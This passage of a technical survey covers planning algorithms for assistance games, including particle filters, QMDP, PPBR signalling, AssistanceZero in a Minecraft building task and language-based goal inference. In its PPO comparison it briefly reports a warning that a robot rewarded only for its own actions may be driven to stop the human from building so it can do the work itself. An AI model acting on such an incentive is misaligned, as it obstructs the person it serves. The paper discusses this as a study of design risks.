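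People can also lose track of the robot's belief because they forget what has happened. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, study a simulated user who makes good decisions from an unreliable memory. Their nested particle filter has outer particles for how quickly she forgets and, for each of these, inner particles for what she might now remember. After every action, the filter:

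1. simulates forgetting in each inner particle;
2. computes what she would believe about the world with that memory;
3. weights the particle by how likely she would then be to take the action it has just seen;
4. adds up the inner weights to update the weight of each forgetting rate.

In the test, the user had to see an object in one room and then turn towards the matching object at the end of a corridor. At every step, she lost each memory with a fixed probability. If this probability is 0.4, a single memory survives five steps only about 8% of the time, so she learned to look at the object more than once. The filter's average error in estimating the forgetting rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100.

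Zhu and colleagues then used the filter in an assistant that could remind the user of what she had seen, suggest an action or do nothing. It rarely interrupted users who forgot slowly. It gave more reminders to those who forgot at a moderate rate, and mostly suggested actions to those who would have forgotten a reminder almost immediately. As in the PFHDP experiments, the users were simulated from the model that the filter assumed. The assistant was also given the form of the memory model and a precomputed policy for each of 11 forgetting rates.

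A robot in an assistance game could track b̂ with the same structure. The outer particles would represent the prior that the human attributes to the robot or how quickly she forgets, and the inner ones her current estimate of the robot's belief. If each estimate were itself a filter with 100 particles, ten outer particles with 100 inner particles each would require 100,000 belief updates after every action.

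## Shortening the planning horizon

A robot can avoid much of this computation by planning only a step or two ahead and using a rough estimate for everything later. Whether this is safe depends mainly on how the robot will learn what the human wants.

### QMDP

Tan and Xu used one such estimate, QMDP, at the end of their simulated paths, but a robot can also choose its actions with QMDP alone. The method comes from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). For each θ, the solver first computes Q_θ(s, a^R), the value of every robot action to a robot that knows θ. During play, the robot averages these values over its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

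Q(s, b, a^R) = Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a^R)

With six recipes and four actions, the solver has to solve six ordinary MDPs, and each decision then takes 24 lookups.

The average would be exact if the robot learned θ right after its next action. The robot can't do better than that, so QMDP never underestimates the value of a belief, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) points out. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that the fast informed bound is at least as accurate as QMDP. This method assumes that the robot knows the current hidden state but has to infer the next one from what it observes. In an assistance game it is no more accurate than QMDP, because θ is fixed and a robot that knows it now will still know it in the next round.

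Suppose the human is on the phone and the robot has to serve her either a sandwich or soup. The two meals are equally likely to be the right one. Serving the right meal earns a reward of 1, and serving the wrong one earns 0. The robot has two rounds. In the first, it can serve a meal, wait, or interrupt her with a question, which reduces the reward by 0.1 and reveals which meal is right.

| First action | QMDP's estimate | True value |
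|---|---|---|
| serve a meal now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| wait | 1 | 0.5 |
| ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |

QMDP assigns waiting a value of 1 because it assumes that the robot will know the answer by the second round. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing and has to guess. It would do the same even if asking the question reduced its reward by only 0.001. Without a deadline, it would wait forever, because in every round it would expect to know the answer in the next.

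QMDP does choose the question if the robot isn't allowed to wait, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. But it does so only because asking is then the least penalised way to put off the decision. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, overlook this when they use the tiger problem to show that QMDP never listens. With their numbers, QMDP values listening at 99 and opening a door at 50, so it does listen. Their other example, a drone looking for a car, is sound. The drone can rise to see the whole area, but it never does, because flying to a neighbouring cell has a smaller penalty.

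Their test for such trouble is still useful, because a modeller can apply it without solving the POMDP. It looks for actions that produce an observation but that a robot would never take if it knew the goal, such as the question above. If the information is worth more than it costs, QMDP loses at least the difference, here 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. (The baseline has to be the best plan that doesn't use the question. Arora and colleagues' formula subtracts the optimal value, which already includes asking.)

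Murphy (2000) notes in *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* that looking further ahead partly solves the problem. In the phone example, one extra step is enough. The robot works out what it would believe after each first action and applies QMDP only in the second round. This gives the true values in the table.

### When information comes free

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as "merely incidental". But in many assistance problems, the robot gets plenty of information incidentally. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used QMDP for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Every movement of the joystick is evidence about what the person is reaching for, so the robot has little reason to seek more. They also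 consider it an advantage that the robot will never work against the user just to learn something.

QMDP lets the robot help before it is sure of the goal. In one experiment, people used the arm to pick up a bite of food from a plate. An older method, which waited until it was confident about a single bite, took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping and helped only 31% of the time. With QMDP, the robot turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites at once. People finished faster, used the joystick less and preferred QMDP. In a simpler grasping task they were also faster, but had no clear preference. In a gift-wrapping task with a separate robot, people spent less time idle or colliding with it, but the results for total time were mixed.

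Javdani and colleagues assume that the user doesn't change her goal or her actions in response to the robot's help. This keeps the calculation simple, but a robot that uses their method can't plan to make her actions more informative.

Two more recent methods do plan for that, by looking several steps ahead and valuing information about the person's goal as well as progress towards it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* has the robot steer the person towards states where different goals require different next moves. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the robot takes the actions that suit many goals. Each action in that task can be taken only once, so the person has to choose from actions that suit fewer goals and reveal more about hers. The robot in the cooking game gets some of this benefit when it prepares the meat, which both recipes need.

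### Myopic rules

A myopic rule considers only the next action. Fern and colleagues expected such rules to work well for assistants because a person's first few actions often reveal her goal. The rule described earlier for helper-action MDPs, which limits the number of rejected offers, is myopic.

The rule still limits rejections when the prior is wrong. If the assistant gives a goal a probability of 1/8, a person with that goal can reject at most three offers, because each rejection at least halves the probability that remains. This holds even if the goal's true probability is much higher. On average, a wrong prior raises the limit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far it is from the true prior. An assistant that knows nothing about the person can treat all goals as equally likely, which limits rejections to log₂ of the number of goals, whatever the person's goal is. Fern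 and colleagues also prove that the rule is exactly optimal if each goal has only one acceptable action in each state (Theorem 7).

But the rule eliminates a goal as soon as the person turns down help that suits it, so one absent-minded rejection can rule out what she wants.

For problems where help can do harm, Fern and colleagues compare QMDP with policy rollout, which estimates the value of an action by simulating the person finishing the task without further help. Rollout can make an assistant more useful, even though it looks cruder. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that the person needs flour. Fetching it saves her one action if the robot is right and adds one if it is wrong, so the expected saving is 0.2 actions. Under QMDP, the robot waits, because QMDP assumes that the robot will know the right ingredient next turn and can then save her a full action. Under rollout, the robot fetches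 the flour, because rollout assumes that it will have no later chance to help.

Fern and colleagues saw this difference when 12 students cooked with an assistant in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes. Rollout saved 64% of the students' actions and the QMDP version saved 54%. The QMDP version tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest. In a second game, the assistant opened doors for a person crossing a grid. Rollout saved 55% and the QMDP version saved 51%. Choosing doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%.

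Fern and colleagues also tested deeper search on simulated users. In the door game, it raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but the time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, it made no significant difference and took up to 75 times as long. The assistant couldn't ask the user questions in either game, and Fern and colleagues would expect some look-ahead to be needed when it can.

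### Subtasks and multi-step actions

Making each decision cover more time also shortens a plan. If preparing tomatoes means fetching, washing and chopping them, a robot that plans in whole subtasks makes one decision instead of three. Before it knows which recipe the human wants, it can help with a subtask that several recipes share.

In *Exploiting prior knowledge in Intelligent Assistants*, Natarajan, Tadepalli and Fern describe a person's behaviour as a tree of subtasks with rules that connect them. In one of their games, gathering a resource means collecting it and then taking it to a store of the same type. An assistant that has seen someone take gold to the gold store can use the rule to predict where she will take wood. Without the rule, it would have to learn each case separately.

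In simulations of two small games, an assistant with both the tree and the rules helped more than one with either alone, and an assistant with neither helped least. The simulated users behaved as the tree described, so the test doesn't show what happens when a person organises her work differently. The assistant used the tree only to improve its guesses about the goal. It still chose its actions one at a time by rollout, and Natarajan and colleagues leave planning with the tree to future work.

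Macro-actions shorten the plan. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (He, Brunskill and Roy, 2014) defines a macro-action as a fixed sequence of actions that the robot carries out regardless of what it observes along the way. If the human and the robot each have four actions, a search six rounds ahead has 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, branches. If the robot chooses among four macro-actions of three steps each, it has 4² = 16 possible sequences. The human can still respond in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways, so 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 branches remain.

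Ruijie He and colleagues avoid listing the possible observations in problems where a formula gives the distribution of beliefs after a macro-action. A cooking robot could sample the human's replies instead of listing them all. It could also respond to her during play if, like their planner, it carried out only the first step of the chosen macro-action, observed the result and planned again.

The robot can only make plans that its macro-actions allow. If the only ones in the cooking game were "bread, bread" and "wait, wait", it could never plan to make soup. He and colleagues rely on an expert to supply good macro-actions. A modeller can check them by comparing the value of the best macro-action plan with the QMDP value. The optimal value lies between the two, because limiting the robot to macro-actions can only lower the value of its best plan and QMDP can only overestimate the optimal value.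 If the two are close, the macro-action plan is nearly optimal.

Well-chosen macro-actions can also gather information that QMDP would miss. *Approximate Planning in POMDPs with Macro-Actions* (Theocharous and Kaelbling, 2003) describes a simulated robot in a building where it couldn't tell two junctions apart. With QMDP, it kept turning left and right. With a macro-action for driving to the end of the corridor, it reached a third junction, worked out where it was and went on to its goal. The planner had to store values for about 1,000 beliefs with macro-actions, compared with 3,500 with single steps. A full grid would have had about 55 billion.

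### Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response

QMDP is usually too optimistic because the robot may not know the goal after one step. Lazarski and Fisac look for games in which the human can make sure that it does. Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR, July 2026), finds a signal for each goal and checks that signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

The human acts first in each round. Let Q_O(s, a^H, a^R; θ) be the value of a pair of actions if both players know θ from the next round on, and V_O(s; θ) the most that two fully informed players can earn. The method builds up four models of the players:

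- H0 is a Boltzmann-rational human who acts as though she were alone. Her β is written β_H.
- R1 is a robot that takes her for H0. It is Boltzmann-rational too, with its own β_R, and judges its actions by the expected Q_O under its updated belief.
- H2 is a human who expects to work with R1. She values each action by the average Q_O over R1's possible responses, and chooses with the same β_H as H0.
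- R3 is a robot that takes her for H2. It updates its belief accordingly and takes the action with the highest expected Q_O. This is the robot that actually plays.

### The block game

Lazarski and Fisac illustrate the method with a human and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each player places one block, and both receive +1 for every correct block and −1 for every wrong one:

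| Human, robot | Reward for wide | Reward for tall |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the probability the robot assigns to H0 wanting the wide shape. A perfectly rational H0 always chooses the side if she wants the wide shape, and chooses either place with equal probability if she wants the tall one. When R1 sees her choose the side, this probability rises to b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

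This is the inference ceiling for the block game. More generally, suppose the human's true goal has k good actions and the only other goal has m, including all k. The belief in her true goal can then rise to at most m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)). The earlier ceiling of 3b / (2 + b) for a human who wants a sandwich is the case k = 2 and m = 3.

If b starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 1/3. R1 still favours the tall shape, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the human puts her own block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side. She can't get the wide shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible. In this game, R1 is incorrigible whenever b is below 1/3, and making the human more rational doesn't help.

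H2 gets round the ceiling because she takes R1's occasional mistakes into account. Suppose β_R is 1. After she chooses the side, R1's belief in the wide shape is 1/3, so it expects 2/3 from the side and 4/3 from the top. It chooses the side with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2/3)), or about 0.34. After she chooses the top, R1 is certain of the tall shape and chooses the top with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12. Together with the rewards above, these probabilities give her values:

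| Her action | Value if she wants wide | Value if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| side | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 |
| top | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

H2 has a different best action for each goal. For H0, the side and the top were equally good places to start the tall shape. For H2, the top is better because R1 is then less likely to make a mistake. If H2 is perfectly rational and places her block at the side, R3 can be certain that she wants the wide shape. R3 then completes that shape by placing its own block at the side, even though it initially gave the wide shape a probability of only 0.2.

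### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac call the list of signals a leverage map. For each goal, it lists H2's best actions, provided that none of them is also a best action for another goal. In the block game, it assigns the side to the wide shape and the top to the tall one.

Signalling loses no reward if the pair can still earn V_O after every action in the map. Here the pair can still earn the full reward of 2 after either signal. A game is action-separable at a given state and belief if, in the limit as both players become perfectly rational, every goal has a signal and no signal loses reward.

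Theorem 1 states that in an action-separable game the limiting policies of H2 and R3 are optimal for the whole game, however long it lasts. The human's first action reveals her goal to the robot, so QMDP's assumption holds and both then play as informed players would. Because signaling the goal loses no reward, they earn V_O in total. No pair of policies can earn more, so neither player can gain by changing and there is no need to compute H4 or R5.

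The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Find H0's best actions for each goal.
2. For each human action, compute R1's belief and the probabilities of its responses, using a finite β_R.
3. Compute H2's value for every action and goal.
4. List H2's best actions for each goal. If an action appears under two goals, stop and report that the game isn't separable.
5. Check that each listed action still allows the pair to earn V_O. If one doesn't, stop in the same way.
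6. Return the map. The robot looks up the human's action, reads off her goal and responds as an informed partner would.

This takes time proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|, or 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 basic operations for two recipes and four actions each for the human and the robot. The count excludes computing the tables of Q_O, V_O and H0's values, which requires solving ordinary MDPs for each goal beforehand.

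The method also works on the two-round cooking game if the human moves first in each round. She can't finish either meal alone, so H0 has no reason to prefer any action and R1 learns nothing from what she does. With a belief of 0.5 and a β_R of 1, H2's values are:

| Her first action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| bread | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| tomatoes | 0 | 0.83 |
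| meat | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| waits | 0.62 | 0 |

She uses bread to signal a sandwich and tomatoes to signal soup. The pair can still finish either meal, so the game is separable, and every other finite β_R gives the same map. This map is one of the perfect codes described earlier, and two players who both reason this way would settle on it without discussion.

### Limits of the one-round method

H2 has a clear preference only because R1 sometimes makes mistakes. As β_R grows, R1 makes fewer of them, and the difference between H2's two values shrinks. In the block game, when b is below 1/3, it shrinks roughly as 2·exp(−κ·β_R), where κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b). The human must then be exponentially more rational for R3 to rely on her signal. A very small β_R causes a milder problem, because R1 then responds almost at random whatever she does. With b at 0.2, these are the values of β_H at which seeing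 her choose the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape to one half:

| β_R | β_H needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 545 |

R1 is imaginary, so the modeller can choose a β_R near 1. Even then, R3 is far from certain about a human who makes mistakes. Its belief in the wide shape rises to 0.71 with a β_H of 5 and to 0.95 with a β_H of 10.

R3 also depends on the human behaving like H2. Suppose she is a perfectly rational H0 and wants the wide shape with probability 0.2. R1 always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. R3 always builds the wide shape when she wants it, but it misreads her half the time when she wants the tall one, so it is right only 60% of the time overall. If she behaves like H2, R3 is always right. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, and in the block game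 it lets her get either shape if she knows which action to use. Their only test is a calculation for this game, without human participants.

In some games, the human can't signal without giving up some immediate reward. PPBR would reject her signal in the paperclip example because it lowers her immediate reward by 0.02, although it raises the total reward.

Other games have too few signals. If one action is best for two goals, the robot can narrow down the possibilities but can't identify the goal in one round. Lazarski and Fisac call this split leverage and leave a multi-round method to future work. When there are more goals than human actions, some goals must share an action. With four actions, the method can distinguish at most four recipes, so it fails on the game with six.

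## Learning to predict the goal when there are too many to list

PPBR needs a separate signal for every goal, and a particle filter needs a way to propose the right goal. Neither method is practical in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has about 10^400 possible goals. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the quantities that a planner would calculate from a belief over whole goals, so it never computes the belief itself.

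### The Minecraft game

The human and the robot build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the blueprint θ, which gives the right type for every location. In each step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place a block of a chosen type. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. For example, players can't break air or reach distant locations.

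The reward is the reduction in edit distance, which is the number of place and break actions still needed to match the blueprint. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.) A correct place or break action earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. Placing the wrong type of block where a block belongs should also earn −1 by this definition, because someone has to break the block and place another, but an appendix to the paper gives 0.

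The blueprints come from houses that people designed in an earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues train the robot on some of these houses and test it on others.

### What replaces the belief

In an assistance POMDP, a planner uses its belief to average the reward over θ and to predict the human's next action. AssistanceZero's network learns to produce both results directly from the history of states and actions. It has four heads, which are separate outputs that share the rest of the network:

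| Head | What it predicts | What the search uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a probability for each robot action | deciding which actions to try |
| Value | the total future reward | avoiding simulation to the end of the game |
| Goal | the probability of each block type at each location | estimating immediate rewards |
| Human action | a probability for each human action | simulating what she does next |

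The goal head outputs 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, one for each combination of location and block type. These probabilities don't capture correlations between blocks. Suppose the house is either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The head can correctly give each wall block a 1/2 probability of being stone. But multiplying these probabilities would give a ten-block wall a 1/1,024 probability of being all stone, when the true probability is 1/2.

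The expected immediate reward doesn't depend on these correlations, because each place or break action changes only one location. If an empty location should hold stone with probability 0.7 and air with probability 0.3, placing stone there gives an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The correlations would matter if the reward came only when a wall was finished, as it comes only when a meal is finished in the cooking game.

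Later rewards do depend on the correlations, since the robot can infer from one stone block what to use for the whole wall. After the human places a stone block, the network processes the longer history and outputs new probabilities, which should now favour stone throughout the wall. This replaces a Bayes update. In a video from Laidlaw and colleagues, the robot has built the walls one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the robot helps her break the others.

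During training, the goal head has a lower loss when it assigns a higher probability to the true blueprint. The average loss is lowest when every prediction equals the probability that Bayes' rule gives for that block, assuming the training houses and the model of the human. A real network only approximates this, and its successive predictions may not be consistent with each other. It also isn't guaranteed to be accurate for buildings unlike those it trained on. But it can't permanently lose a goal as a particle filter can, because it recomputes the probabilities from the history each time.

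The network needs memory to predict the goal. In a separate test, the robot built 25% of the house when the network had recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, but built nothing useful without them.

### The search and the training loop

To choose an action, the robot runs a tree search over histories. Each simulation goes through these steps:

1. At history h, choose the robot action with the highest score, Q(h, a^R) + c · π(a^R | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a^R)).
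2. Draw a human action from the human-action head's probabilities.
3. Apply the rules of the game to get the next state, and use the goal head to estimate the reward.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the search reaches a history that isn't in the tree.
5. Run the network on that history and store its outputs.
6. Go back up the tree and update the average result of each robot action, using the estimated rewards and the value head's prediction.

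This is a version of POMCP's score in which Q is the average result and the exploration bonus also depends on π, the policy head's probability. Unlike POMCP, the search doesn't draw a θ for each simulation or finish the game with random actions.

The policy head makes it possible to search among thousands of actions with only 100 simulations. If c is 1 and a history has 100 visits, an untried action with a probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 3, while one with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.001. The search will almost certainly not try the second action.

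Step 3 estimates the two players' rewards from different predictions. The human's action is evidence about the blueprint, so the search estimates her reward from the goal head's prediction after that action. If the probability of stone was 0.5 before she placed a stone block and is 0.95 afterwards, with air as the only alternative, her expected reward is 0.9 instead of 0. The search estimates the robot's reward from the prediction before the human's action. Using the later prediction would give the same result on average, because the robot's choice contains no new information about θ, but the estimate would vary with the human action that the search drew.

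The training loop has three phases, which the program repeats 500 times:

1. Play 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, with a fixed model of the human and the search choosing the robot's actions.
2. Store the results in a buffer that holds 262,144 steps.
3. Draw 65,536 steps from the buffer and adjust the network to reduce its loss.

This comes to about 8.2 million steps of play. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

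| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | differences between the policy head and how often the search tried each action | 1 |
| Value | squared error in the predicted future reward | 0.01 |
| Goal | a low probability for the true blueprint | 3 |
| Earlier goal predictions | changes from the goal head's predictions when the step was first played | rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | a low probability for what the human did | 1 |

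The policy head learns to imitate the search, and the improved head then guides the next search. The fourth term keeps the goal head from overfitting to the houses it has seen most recently. Without this term, the robot built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap.

### The comparison with PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is model-free, which means it makes actions that led to high rewards more likely without predicting what will happen next. They tested each robot on 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human trained to imitate people:

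| Robot | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra loss for placing wrong blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
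| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Small differences between the PPO variants may not mean much, since an appendix lists 0.0% for what appears to be the same setup that scored 3.5%. The last two variants no longer solve the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded only for its own actions may have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

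PPO can easily learn to build a house when it is given the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues believe it fails here because it must learn at the same time to predict the goal and to act on its predictions, using a very noisy reward. Part of the reward comes from the human's actions, which the robot controls only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the next block sometimes gets a reward of −1, and the long games add more noise.

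A correct block earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so placing a block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average. Building is therefore worthwhile only when p is above one half. The robot is usually wrong at the start of training, so with PPO it learns to build little or nothing before it has learned to predict the house. AssistanceZero's goal head can keep learning when the robot does nothing, because it trains on the human's actions and the true blueprint.

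Adding a goal-prediction loss to the best PPO variant lowered its share from 7.2% to 2.8%. This suggests that the network's predictions help only if the robot also plans with them. But comparing AssistanceZero with PPO doesn't isolate the benefit of planning, because AssistanceZero trained on 8.2 million steps and PPO on 4.9 million, and AssistanceZero used far more computation per training decision.

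AssistanceZero performed just as well without search during the test, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation before each action. Training had already built the benefits of search into the policy head. A trained robot can therefore choose each action by running the network once.

### What AssistanceZero does and doesn't solve

AssistanceZero approximates the robot's best response to one fixed model of the human. Like any method that plans only for the robot, it doesn't solve the joint game and can't invent a code for the two players to communicate with. Whether the robot helps real people depends on how well the model predicts them.

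There is also no bound on how far the robot is from the best response. The 27% could be close to the most that any robot could build with this human, or far below it. Testing a robot that knows the blueprint would give a rough upper limit, although it may be out of reach for any robot that has to infer the goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that AssistanceZero performs well in practice but that learning to play such games provably optimally remained an open problem. Their guarantee covers repeated one-round games, not building a house over hundreds of steps.

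### Learning a belief without knowing the true goals

The goal head needs the true blueprint for every training game. A simulator can supply it, but recordings of people at home rarely come with a list of what they wanted. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to infer goals without such labels. The model reads what a person has done and lists several possible goals θ_i with probabilities q_i. Its training reward is

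Σ q_i · log[ P(actions | θ_i) · P(θ_i) ] − Σ q_i · log q_i

where a planner or another language model estimates how likely the actions are under each goal.

For a given list of goals, this reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Suppose two goals have products P(actions | θ) · P(θ) of 0.03 and 0.01. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give a reward of −3.22, while a probability of 1 on the first goal gives −3.51. Without the second sum, which measures the spread of the probabilities, a probability of 1 on the first goal would give the highest reward. An implementation also has to merge duplicates, because listing the first goal twice and leaving out the second would raise the reward to −2.81.

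In a simulated household, a helper using a small model trained this way made the main agent 19.1% faster, compared with 2.3% before training. The gain fell to 10.3% when the model gave only one goal, and to 5.2% without the second sum. When 12 volunteers controlled the main agent, the trained model made them 19.7% faster. The much larger Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues don't model a person who reasons about what the helper will infer.

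*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a goal belief together with a policy that decides how much control to give the robot, so the quality of the assistance also shapes the belief. AssistanceZero instead separates prediction from action.

### Goals expressed in language

Unlike a blueprint, which has a fixed list of locations, a request such as "help me plan dinner" has no fixed list of parts. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace θ with a set of sentences that can change during a conversation. For example, a shopper might ask for a cake and later add that it has to be dairy-free. Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals, remove unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. They don't claim that it is optimal or that it converges.

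GOOD can rank the right goal first only if that goal is among its candidates. On 30 multiple-choice questions where the candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison always picked it, while direct prompting picked it 56–63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates, pairwise comparison scored 33%, about the same as the other methods. In shopping, robot and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that didn't track goals, but it cost somewhat more to run. Language models did most of the scoring.

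Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add a decision about when to ask questions. They argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in natural language. Their assistant, REVOIR, assumes a fixed model of the user and works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several possible intentions and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
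2. It estimates the reward for acting now, including what the assistant could gain if the user corrects a mistake.
3. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates the reward for acting after each answer.
4. The assistant asks the best question if the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking and answering. Otherwise it acts.

This is the same one-step look-ahead that solved the phone example. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR did best when it updated its beliefs about each part of the user's preferences independently, much as AssistanceZero predicts each block separately.

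On ambiguous questions, methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. The extra questions didn't improve accuracy because learning more about someone's intention is useful only if it changes what the assistant should do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users, and in the cooking tasks REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started to act. It also can't plan a series of questions that becomes useful only after the last answer.

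Other systems look further ahead. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) has a language model propose what an ambiguous instruction means and where hidden objects might be, then runs a tree search over those hypotheses. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) chooses conversational actions by their long-term effect on uncertainty about the user's target. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) again uses a particle filter, this time for a robot arm. A language model proposes the goals, and the filter weights each one by how well it fits the user's joystick movements.

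Some assistants learn from the conversation history without an explicit belief, as PPO did in Minecraft. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar problem with noise. Sparse rewards and unpredictable users make it hard to learn the value of a conversation from limited data, so the paper derives a reward for each turn. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also uses a reward for each turn, in place of an explicit belief. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to anticipate the user's responses and penalizes it for long conversations and messages.

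Language models don't reliably resolve this uncertainty without such methods. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models vague requests and tested whether they could pick the intended task from 15 candidates after talking to a simulated user. The models averaged 22% in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. People reached 48% in a comparison study. GPT-5.4 usually committed to a task within about two turns. Further training improved a small model, but it still did worse than people. The models used little or no reasoning in these tests, so the results may understate what they can do with more.

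In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid inferring the goal. They train a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, and to leave important decisions to her. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

Most of the conversational assistants above learn or plan with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the user determines how the conversation continues after each reply, so a simulator that responds unlike real people trains the assistant for the wrong environment.

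## Checking the solution against real people and wrong models of them

All these methods find a plan that suits an assumed model of human behaviour. If real people behave differently, the plan may not help them much, or may get in their way. A modeller can test for this by pairing the robot with simulated humans it wasn't designed for, then with people, and by comparing the model's predictions with what people did.

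### Swapping the human model

Malik and colleagues tested robots with unexpected humans in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. They used four models of the human. In two of them she was pedagogic, choosing her actions as in the joint solution, and in the other two she acted as though she were alone. One human of each kind was perfectly rational and the other was Boltzmann-rational, or "noisy" for short. They computed a robot plan for each model and then paired every robot with every human. These are the proportions of games in which the pair made the right meal:

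| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects rational loner | Robot expects noisy loner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Rational loner | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Noisy loner | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The human's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's model of it. Three robots averaged 76% or 77% across the four humans, and the one that expected a noisy loner averaged 66%. That robot was the best partner for a noisy loner, but it failed a quarter of the time with teachers. In a population of only rational teachers and noisy loners, it would beat the robot that expects a noisy teacher only if more than about 77% were noisy loners. The averages in the table weight all four humans equally, so a modeller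 who knows more about the likely users should adjust the weights.

Small differences between the robots probably mean little. A robot with the right model of the human should do at least as well as any other, but when the human was a rational loner, the robot that expected a rational loner scored 0.70 and the one that expected a rational teacher scored 0.74. The spreads Malik and colleagues report are about what single yes-or-no outcomes would produce, so they don't show how precise the averages are.

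The perfect scores in the top row may also be too optimistic for real people. Two players who had chosen their codes separately would often misunderstand each other, but the rational teacher always succeeded, even with a robot that expected a loner. She presumably knew each robot's plan and adapted to it, whereas someone meeting a robot for the first time wouldn't know its plan. If she did know the plans, her 75% with the last robot would mean that its plan could produce only three of the four meals.

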